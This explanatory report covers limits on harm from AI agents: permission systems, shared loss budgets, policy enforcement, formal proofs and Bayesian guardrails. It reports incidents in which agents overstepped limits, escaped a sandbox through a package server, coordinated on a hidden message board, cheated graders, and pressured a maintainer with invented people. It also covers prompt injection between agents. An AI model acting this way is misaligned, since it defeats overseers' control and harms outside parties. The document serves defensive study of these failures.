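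Other tests found a larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59 of the same tasks but let at least 20 attacks through. *SecureClaw* presents a competing system and tests adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, so its results may understate how well either can perform.

The policies seem to account for much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks on and found that it blocked every attack but became far less useful. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also left the policies off, but very few of their attacks succeeded, so the two studies probably used different kinds of attacks. Separating the planner from the data stops attacks that add steps, but policies are needed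 to stop attacks that corrupt a value inside a legitimate step.

CaMeL also has trouble when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in the data. When told to follow a file's instructions precisely, the planner in *The LLMbda Calculus* wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained, which again exposed the agent to attack. Alice's to-do list poses the same problem.

### One budget for many agents

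If the shop ran 20 copies of its agent, each with a $10,000 cap, it could lose $200,000 in a day without any copy exceeding its cap. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a single account shared by a fleet of agents. The account charges each action for the loss that would remain after every attempt to reverse the action or recover the money.

Nobody knows that loss in advance, so the charge is a high quantile of it, such as the amount the loss stays below in 95% of cases. Mohammadi simulated agents that buy supplies for a company. On average, the company recovers 75% of a purchase's price and loses 25%, but the 95% quantile of the loss is 52%. A typical $15,000 purchase therefore uses up $7,800 of the budget, although its expected loss is $3,750. Before each purchase, software outside the agents adds the charge to the balances of the agent, its workflow and the company,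 and refuses the purchase if any of them would go over budget. A company budget of $250,000 covers 32 typical purchases, which have a total expected loss of $120,000.

In the main simulation, 50 agents could each order up to $50,000 at a time, and all reacted to the same news of rising prices. With individual limits alone, the fleet exceeded the company's $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, and losses averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, losses reached 48 times the limit. The shared budget kept average losses at about half the limit whatever the size of the fleet. Halting the fleet after losses reached the limit worked less well, because the agents had already committed the money. The budget let through every routine purchase before the rush but only 14% of those during it. Once the budget was spent, even routine purchases had to wait for the next budget period.

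The budget failed when the charges were wrong. Losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs when charges were half the correct amount, in 77% when dishonest agents passed off final payments as refundable, and in 59% when the event that set off the purchases also reduced the recoverable share from 75% to 25%. That kind of shared cause is realistic, since Mohammadi found in records of public agent tests that a single planted instruction produced the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it.

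The budget strictly limits total charges, but it limits actual losses only if someone has estimated the charges well. The refund server doesn't need such estimates because it counts every refund at its full amount. However, counting full amounts can allow less buying. In Mohammadi's simulation, charges based on the type of purchase allowed 1.8 times as much buying as a cap on face value.

### Why permissions do not simply add up

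The $10,000 cap applies only to payments that the agent makes itself. An employee handles refunds beyond the cap, and probably reads the agent's notes on each case. If a fraudster gets the agent to write 75 convincing notes, the employee might approve another 75 refunds of $200 each, or $15,000. The shop would then lose $25,000 that day, even though the agent stayed within its cap.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that least privilege overlooks what an agent can bring about through other agents. An agent with no access to some data may still have the authority to approve another agent's access. It may also influence agents that hold permissions it lacks, by handing them work or writing to a file they read. Parisel proposes adding "least autonomy" to least privilege so that a review covers these indirect effects too.

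The method maps influence between agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow counts only if the permissions involved are far enough apart in the company's structure, as measured by a score whose threshold the company chooses. Two resources that share only the company score 1/2, two in the same department score 1/8, and each further level they share divides the score by four. Sensitive data can raise the score to as much as double. An agent's effective reach includes everything that agents further along the arrows can do.

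Parisel illustrates the theory with an example but has not tested it in a real company. The map overstates the danger by design, since an arrow means only that influence is possible. Overstating is the safer error when bounding harm, but if most agents in a company can message one another, the map may connect nearly everything and give little guidance on what to fix first.

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that even when CaMeL protects every agent separately, a coordinating agent can copy untrusted text into its request to a second agent, which then treats the text as a trusted instruction. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests took this route. They also proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents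 through separate channels. No attack in the tests got past it, but it reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Who sets the permissions

A permission system enforces whatever permissions somebody has chosen, and both people and models often choose more than a task needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held, and another analysis in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. In a study of 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

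Making models more cautious would not solve this. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted sensitive or unused ones. At one setting, Noyan's classifier left out a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%.

Users who are asked for permission each time may well get used to approving and stop reading the requests closely. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from the AI company Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though most of those requests may have been harmless. The risk of inattention is a reason to prefer designs like Progent's, which rarely ask.

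### What limits cost

Permission limits that block harmful actions will usually block some legitimate ones too. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a banking test that let the agent pay only people on a list of known payees. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models because the list blocked a legitimate payment to someone new. Both models had already resisted every attack in the test, so the list made the agents less useful without preventing any loss. But the test included only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks, so it provides little evidence about attacks that would fool the models. If one did, the list would still block payments to anyone not on it.

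Parkinson and colleagues expect that people with narrow permissions will approve broad increases so that they can get on with their work. There is little direct evidence of how often organisations loosen limits for this reason, but it could happen at the refund shop. Suppose that after a holiday sale the shop owes 400 customers $40 each, or $16,000 in a day. The cap lets 250 refunds through and sends 150 to an employee. At four minutes each, those 150 take 10 hours and cost $300 at $30 an hour. The manager might raise the cap because they see this cost every busy day, while the losses that the cap prevents never appear in the accounts.

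People are most tempted to loosen the cap when it regularly blocks legitimate work and nobody can remember an attack. Some changes that look minor would remove most of the protection. If the shop exempted refunds of up to $40 from the daily total, a hijacked agent could pay out $40 in each of 20,000 cases a day, for a total of $800,000.

Parkinson and colleagues suggest starting an agent with little access and letting it borrow more, up to a limit set by its owner. The extra access would expire automatically. They have worked through an example but not yet tested the idea on real agents. The shop could similarly raise its total to $16,000 for the three days after the sale, with a setting that reverts by itself. The shop's owner had agreed to absorb $10,000 on a bad day, so someone would have to ask the owner about the other $6,000 before the sale.

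## Checking that a limit holds

The refund shop's bound on harm depends on three assumptions: the payment server works, nobody changes its settings, and the agent has no other way to pay. These are hard to check as stated, because "the server works" is too vague to test and nobody can test for other ways to pay without first deciding where to look.

A checkable assumption names something that a person can inspect or try. It also helps to record who last checked it, when, and how much the shop could lose if it turns out to be false. The shop's list might have five entries:

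| Assumption | For the refund agent | A way to check it | Loss if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every path out is known | Only the payment server can send the shop's money | Compare the provider's statement with the server's total every day | Up to the balance of the account |
| Shared services are safe | Nothing the agent sends can change the server's total or settings | Have skilled testers attack the server from the agent's position | Up to $4 million a day if the total stops counting |
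| Credentials are narrow | The agent's login can request a refund on the open case and nothing else | Try every other kind of request with that login | Depends on what else the login opens |
| Separate agents stay separate | All copies of the agent draw on one total, and none can write to another's case | Send many requests at the same instant | $200,000 a day for 20 copies with separate totals |
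| Someone acts on alarms | An employee can stop all payments at any hour, and will | Hold an unannounced drill | $10,000 for each day of delay |

The daily comparison with the provider's statement is probably the most useful of these checks, because it can reveal a route that nobody thought of. If $10,600 left the account and the server counted only $10,000, the other $600 left by another route, and the shop can start looking for that route, although the $600 has already gone.

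Sending many requests at once can reveal a more ordinary fault. Suppose the day's total is $9,800 and 20 copies of the agent each request a $200 refund at the same time. If the server reads the total for all 20 requests before adding any of them, each appears to fit under the cap, and the total reaches $13,800. A tester who sent the requests one at a time would see the server accept the first and reject the second, and would conclude that the cap worked.

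### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because they would have hidden what the models could do, which left isolation as the main safeguard.

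In its longer technical report, OpenAI describes the isolation it had assumed. Each run had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the sandbox. The sandboxes could not reach the internet. Many tasks needed standard software packages, so the sandboxes could reach a shared server that supplied them, and that server had internet access. Agents working on separate tasks should have had no contact with one another.

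The sandboxes had no direct internet access, as described, but the description left out an indirect path through the package server. Although OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, the server's software contained vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, and the agents used them to reach the internet.

The credentials were also too broad. Many runs shared a login that let agents upload files to the package server as well as download them. Agents began leaving notes for one another there, and the notes grew into a message board where supposedly separate runs shared discoveries and divided up work. At first, agents didn't have to break into anything to use the board, because the shared login allowed it.

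Four of the assumptions in the table therefore depended on the same server, so an assessor would have been wrong to count them as four independent safeguards. The server was the unlisted path out, the unsafe shared service, the place where the broad login worked, and the meeting point for agents that should have stayed apart.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. They also took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold.

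### What pressed on the limit

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the 198 may have no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the board, so difficulty and long working time probably both contributed to its use.

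Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they had read that the grader would also check how they found it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include that check, which made much of the effort pointless even by the test's own scoring.

A model's tendencies affect how hard and how often it tries to get past a limit. An agent with an easy task may never try, so tests of the limit should include tasks that are impossible to complete within it.

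### Why the warnings did not stop it

The warnings began about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

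On 4 July the agents used the package server so heavily that it stopped working. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different weakness.

The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. They repaired a compromised server and accidentally wiped the board in the process. But many agents still shared one server with internet access, which was the arrangement that had failed. OpenAI had also trained the research model while the board and the internet route were open, so the model had probably learned to look for both. Alerts about hacking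 may also be easy to discount when the test consists of hacking.

Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, a day after another alert on its own systems.

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, also published a 91-page analysis of the incident. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so OpenAI is the main source for why those warnings led to nothing.

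OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but it was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitors after the incident with this behaviour in mind. An earlier alert would help only if it led someone to stop the run, which the June alert did not do.

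### Independent limits and fast responses

OpenAI concluded that no single control should count as fully reliable, and that each security goal needs several independent controls. It now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and puts them behind two separate layers of network isolation. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

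Two limits are independent only if the same failure cannot defeat both. The refund shop could ask its payment provider to decline anything above $12,000 a day, so a fault in the payment server would cost at most $12,000 rather than $4 million. But if one employee's password can change both settings, anyone who steals it can remove both limits.

A 30-minute rule would not save the shop's first $10,000, because the agent handles about 14 cases a minute and would reach the daily total in under four minutes if it paid $200 in each. But the rule would prevent losses on later days. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the June alert and the July shutdown, with a short pause in the middle. At $10,000 a day, a delay that long would cost the shop $220,000.

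### Broken limits and permitted actions

On 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond their task. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other two from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol.

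Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not try to break out. A bound on harm to AISI's own systems would have held, but no comparable limit applied to what the agents could do to everyone else.

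The difference affects how the problem gets fixed. If an agent gets past a control, engineers need to find out why it failed and whether other controls have the same weakness. Someone has to reconsider the permission if the action was allowed, since every control may have worked as designed. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. The refund agent also has permissions like this, since it could promise a customer $5,000 in a message without breaking any limit.

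Difficult tasks also contributed to the overstepping here. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so fixing the tasks would make overstepping less likely but wouldn't remove the need for a limit.

News reports do not always separate the two kinds of incident. In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, Alspach (2026) places AISI's case after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about models that "broke free of their constraints" during hacking tests. AISI's agents had internet access from the start, so that phrase does not reliably show whether a control failed, and readers cannot tell from it whether one failed in Anthropic's case.

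A further case looks more like a broken limit. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining public traces of OpenAI agents that had reportedly targeted the Australian government and other organisations. The agents seem to have been collecting health statistics and other data. When they had trouble, they used outside services to get round their sandbox's restrictions, and they gained access to some staging environments, where developers test changes before publishing them. Some records were missing, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. The reported activity ran from March to September, so if those dates are right, some of it came after OpenAI announced its new controls in late August.

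### Making test environments safer

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October. It had promised three changes before restarting the riskiest tests, and reports that it has made them:

- Tighter controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.
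- Monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, general security monitoring had caught the problem only after the fact, up to three days after it began.
- Evaluation designs that assume a capable model may exceed its task and limit in advance what it could then do. AISI also committed to checking that each task has a solution by the intended route.

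AISI calls this the first phase of the work. Its staff ended every run within an hour of noticing the problem in July, so the new monitoring mainly addresses the days before anyone noticed.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends that organisations work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access before they begin a test. It also recommends limiting permissions, issuing short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. Organisations are advised to fix vulnerabilities and use what they learn from incidents in later tests. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which is consistent with the distinction between a limit and an instruction.

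In July, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, had recommended more broadly that organisations isolate agents, strictly control how systems interact, and use overlapping layers of controls (ASD, 2026). It also told them to validate outside tools and dependencies before deployment. That advice applies directly to a package server, though ordinary validation might well have missed vulnerabilities unknown to the server's own developer.

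The November guidance covers only testing, so it would not apply to the refund agent once customers are using it. But testing and training now need separate attention. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks are emerging earlier, while developers are still building their systems. OpenAI's message board began during training, so a safety case that covered only the finished product would have missed it.

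### Signs that a limit is weaker than claimed

Some signs of a weak limit are visible before any harm occurs:

- The description covers only direct access. "No internet access" or "no access to the bank account" means little until someone has listed what the neighbouring services can reach.
- Several assumptions depend on the same server, login or person.
- Someone fixed an earlier failure by closing one hole and restarted the system without asking whether the same arrangement could fail in another way.
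- The last serious check used a less capable model.
- Staff find files, accounts or outages that they cannot explain. For the shop, an unexplained $40 difference between the server's total and the provider's statement matters as much as a large one, because either could mean that there is a second way to pay.
- An agent succeeds by a route that nobody intended. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a successful cheat may reveal a path that the designers missed.
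- An agent knows something that it should have had no way to learn. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation by name and inferred who was operating it, despite some initial countermeasures. The agent had not escaped, but more information was reaching it than the designers had planned.
- Nobody has practised stopping the system, or the person on duty needs permission from someone who may be asleep.

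None of these proves that the bound is false, so the shop doesn't have to shut the agent down each time one appears. It could lower the daily total from $10,000 to $2,000 until someone rechecks the assumption in question. On a day with 250 refunds of $40, that would send 200 of them to employees and cost about $400 in staff time. But if the suspected fault is in the server, the lower total may not hold either, and the shop should ask the payment provider to set the temporary limit.

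## What formal proof adds

Formal verification uses one argument to cover every sequence of requests that the shop's payment server could receive. Tests could miss a fault, however many the shop runs, because there are far more sequences than anybody could try. If each of a day's 20,000 cases brings a request for a whole number of dollars from 1 to 200, the number of possible sequences for that day has about 46,000 digits.

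A formal proof starts from a specification, which states exactly what must always be true, and a mathematical description of how the system responds to each input. The proof then shows that the behavior described meets the specification for every possible input.

### A proof about the payment server

Suppose the specification is that the day's total, T, never exceeds $10,000. A simple mathematical model of the server has three rules:

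- At midnight, T is 0.
- If a request for a dollars arrives and T + a is at most 10,000, the server pays and T becomes T + a.
- If T + a is more than 10,000, the server refuses and T stays the same.

T starts the day at 0, which is within the limit. If T is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the server either leaves T unchanged or raises it to a value it has just checked to be within the limit. T is therefore within the limit after any number of requests, in any order. This is a proof by induction, and it does not involve the AI model.

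A real server could still pay out $13,800, as in the fault with 20 simultaneous requests, because the three rules assume that the server finishes each request before it starts the next. A more faithful description splits each request into reading the total, comparing and adding, and allows steps from different requests to interleave. The proof then fails because T may have risen between the reading and the adding. An engineer who cannot prove that step has found the fault. The usual repair is a lock that makes each request wait until the previous one finishes, after which the simple proof applies again.

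The specification can also be wrong. Suppose the server subtracts a refund from T when an employee cancels it, but some cancellations arrive after the money has left. The shop could then pay out $12,000 even though T never passes $10,000, because the specification limits a number in the server's memory rather than the money leaving the shop's account.

### Proofs about ordinary software

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was the labor it required. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about one working day for every two lines of code.

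AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which feed generated inputs into a library and check for crashes. Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each test into a specification covering every input under 64 megabytes, and Claude proved that the library met it.

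EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. It adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads structured text.

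The proofs show that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that it computes the right answer. They also assume that the program does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, and they use a mathematical description in place of the Linux operating system. Claude could prove nothing about some entry points until they were repaired, and it could not prove others at all. The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years therefore makes the newer work look somewhat better than it is, since the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing.

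Even the weaker property would help the refund shop. An attacker who finds a memory error in a library the payment server uses may be able to take over the server and switch off the cap. A proof that no input can cause such an error would support the assumption that nothing the agent sends can change the server's settings. The shop would still need a separate proof about the cap.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents to prove deeper properties of more complicated code, the software behind the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One property is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated the program. However, they cover a test program for one-to-one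 messaging rather than the whole Signal library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

### What a reader still has to trust

The Signal proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody needs to read them because a small program called a kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs a particularly good job for language models, since the kernel rejects invalid proofs and the models have to try again. Readers do have to trust the 26,000 lines that state what the agents proved and how the processor behaves. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but still enough to make a subtle mistake hard to find.

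Proof software also has bugs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes one that made the proof language Lean mark a nonsense proof of the theorem as checked. The bug was in a function that cuts up text, not in the logic of Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

An AI can also cheat by proving something easier than the claim it was given. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports false successes during work on two libraries. It also describes automatic checks that reject any change that weakens the claim or adds to what readers must trust. These checks block only tricks that somebody has anticipated.

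In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved. He notes that even seL4 had bugs after its verification, although many experts had reviewed it. AI has multiplied the volume of proofs, and expert reviewers can't keep up. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* asks safety case assessors to check whether the proof is sound and how well the mathematical model matches the deployed system. At the refund shop, that could mean checking that the running server is the version in the proof and uses the lock.

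### Enforcing rules on an agent's tool calls

A proof about the payment server covers only that tool, not dangerous combinations of tools. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that check an agent's earlier actions as well as the call it is about to make. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues designed one of these systems, FORGE, to give a formal guarantee (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

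FORGE records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the later events it may have influenced. It errs on the side of too many links, treating anything the model writes as dependent on everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell which parts the model used.

The shop would write its rules in Datalog, a logical language from database research in which a computer can find a definite answer to every question in finite time. One rule might block a message to a customer if the message depends on another customer's record. Suppose the agent reads Ann's file, writes a summary, and uses the summary in an email to Bob. FORGE traces the email back through the summary to Ann's file and blocks it. It also sends the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something else.

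If the rules forbid an action, FORGE guarantees that the action never happens, whatever the model wants or believes. The guarantee depends on two conditions:

- Complete mediation: every action that the rules cover passes through FORGE before it has any outside effect.
- Faithful observation: the recorded events, links and identities are accurate.

Complete mediation fails if the agent can run code that opens its own network connection, because FORGE doesn't monitor such connections. OpenAI's sandboxes had a similar gap when they could reach the internet through a package server. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that FORGE's code is correct and that the rules express what the organisation wants. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but the translation may be wrong, so a person has to check it.

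Enforcing rules strictly sometimes made agents more useful in tests. Three models handled simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, working under a written policy on matters such as cancellations and refunds. Their average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% when FORGE also enforced the policy, probably because a blocked agent learned what it had done wrong and could correct itself. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly worse. On tasks for a shop, the average rose by only about one point.

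Rules against planted instructions interfered more with ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Progent also used, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Most of the remaining attacks were attempts that FORGE had blocked but the benchmark still counted as successes. Without them, the rate was 0.2%. The guarantee held for the actions it covered, and the attacks that got through used the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

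### Proofs about the neural network

A neural network is also a mathematical object, so researchers can try to prove things about it directly, but the number of cases makes this difficult. In a common design, each artificial neuron either passes on its input, if the input is positive (on), or outputs zero (off). A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits.

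*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks of this size by ruling out large groups of combinations together. The networks came from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each took five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scored five possible responses. One property was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "no need to turn" always stays on the right side of a fixed threshold. Because distance and speed are numbers with a clear meaning, engineers can state such a property exactly.

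Later methods handle larger networks by calculating a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer, and splitting the problem into cases only where the ranges are too wide. In 2022, an annual competition for verification programs included an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But the properties to be verified were modest, typically that very small changes to the pixels of one photograph cannot change its label.

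Researchers have also proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny versions of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Running a network on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impractical as lists get longer. Shorter proofs usually guaranteed lower accuracy, although researchers who understood how a network worked could recover some of the loss. Small errors in that understanding added up through the calculation, which is a bad sign for larger networks.

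It is unclear what one would prove about the language model inside a refund agent, and this may be a bigger obstacle to formal proof than the model's size, which may be hundreds of billions of weights. A proof that slightly rewording a message never changes the agent's decision would help against some tricks, but the decision could still be consistently wrong. To prove that the agent pays only valid claims, somebody would need a formula that separates valid claims from invalid ones. A shop with such a formula could put it in the payment server and skip the proof about the model.

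### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend proof from software to the effects that an AI system has on the world. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the things people care about, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
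- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a probability: the verifier might show that a plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a fire. No one needs to understand the AI system's reasoning, because the verifier can check the consequences of each proposed plan. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed Safeguarded AI, a related programme under Dalrymple, with £59 million.

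The refund cap fits this pattern on a small scale. The world model contains little more than the server, the provider and the bank account, and the specification is one inequality. But if the shop wanted a guarantee that the agent never refunds a working kettle, the world model would also have to include the kettle and the customer's honesty.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach because a proof is only as good as its description of the world, and scientists cannot describe something like human biology in nearly enough detail. It is also hard to specify "harm". A rule that forbids causing any death would stop a hospital from using a drug that saves a thousand patients and kills one, while a rule about the net effect would require someone to put a number on every good and bad result.

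Harm can also come from things the proof doesn't cover. A proof about code assumes that computer memory keeps what the program wrote, but attackers can flip stored bits by repeatedly reading neighbouring parts of a memory chip, a technique called Rowhammer. An employee with the right password can also switch off a fully verified server.

Supporters have reasonable replies to much of this. A world model can be incomplete as long as it overestimates danger, just as engineers design a bridge for more weight than it will carry. It can include several competing descriptions of the world, and the proof can be required to show safety under all of them. The specification can cover one narrow job instead of human values in general. Monitors can compare the world model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the two differ. Supporters also expect AI to write much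 of the mathematics and people to review the proof's assumptions.

These replies are most convincing for jobs such as running a power grid, where engineers already have good equations, and much less convincing for an agent that talks to strangers. A world model that errs toward overestimating danger would have to include the possibility that any customer might be lying, so the agent could guarantee that it never paid a wrong refund only by refusing all refunds.

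The results of 2026 mostly strengthen the verifier. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to writing specifications and mathematical models. They also report that the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked an AI model to translate Anthropic's toolkit for building agents into formal logic. This led to 16 sets of fixes, some for timing faults like the one that could defeat the refund cap. The fixes are valuable, but they don't show that the toolkit is now correct. Progress on the other two parts of the proposal is much harder to see, and there is no comparable result for a general-purpose agent's effects on people.

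### The Bayesian harm bound

One response to the difficulty of modelling the world is not to commit to a single model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start with many theories of how the world works and let the evidence choose among them. A guardrail outside the agent then judges each proposed action as follows:

1. Give every theory a starting probability.
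2. After each observation, raise the probability of theories that predicted it well and lower the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. Keep every theory whose probability is still above a small cutoff.
4. Ask each remaining theory how likely the proposed action is to cause harm, and take the highest answer.
5. Reject the action if that answer is above a threshold.

Suppose the shop is judging refund requests that come from new accounts and include a photo of a broken item. It considers three theories, in which 1%, 10% or 50% of such requests are fraudulent. Their starting probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, respectively. The shop sets the cutoff at 1% and rejects any refund with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, which means passing it to an employee.

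Employees investigate 20 of these requests and find them all honest. Under the first theory, the chance of that result is 0.99^20, or 82%. It is 12% under the second and about one in a million under the third. Bayes' rule multiplies each figure by the theory's starting probability and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The first theory now has a probability of 92%, the second has 8%, and the third drops out. The guardrail still rejects the refunds because the chance of fraud is 10% under the most cautious remaining theory, although it is only 1% under the most likely one. After 60 honest requests, the second theory falls to 0.2% and drops out as well, and the guardrail starts to approve the refunds.

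The guardrail might drop the true theory because of an unlucky run of evidence. Let p be the true theory's starting probability and q its probability at any later time. The proof tracks 1/q, which starts at 1/p and grows when the evidence misleads. If the true theory generates the observations, 1/q does not rise on average from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most d of ever reaching 1/d times its starting value. The probability that q ever falls to d × p or lower is therefore at most d.

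In the example, p is at least 20% whichever theory is true. With d at 5%, d × p is at least 1%, which is why the shop chose that cutoff. The true theory then has at least a 95% chance of staying on the list permanently. As long as it stays, the highest estimate from the theories on the list is at least the true probability of harm, so the guardrail never approves a refund whose true chance of being wrong is above 2%.

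This result does not require the observations to be independent, and it holds at all times simultaneously, so the shop can check as often as it likes. But it limits the chance of harm from each action separately, so the risk accumulates over many actions. If the shop approved 1,000 refunds with a 1% chance of error each, it should expect about 10 wrong ones.

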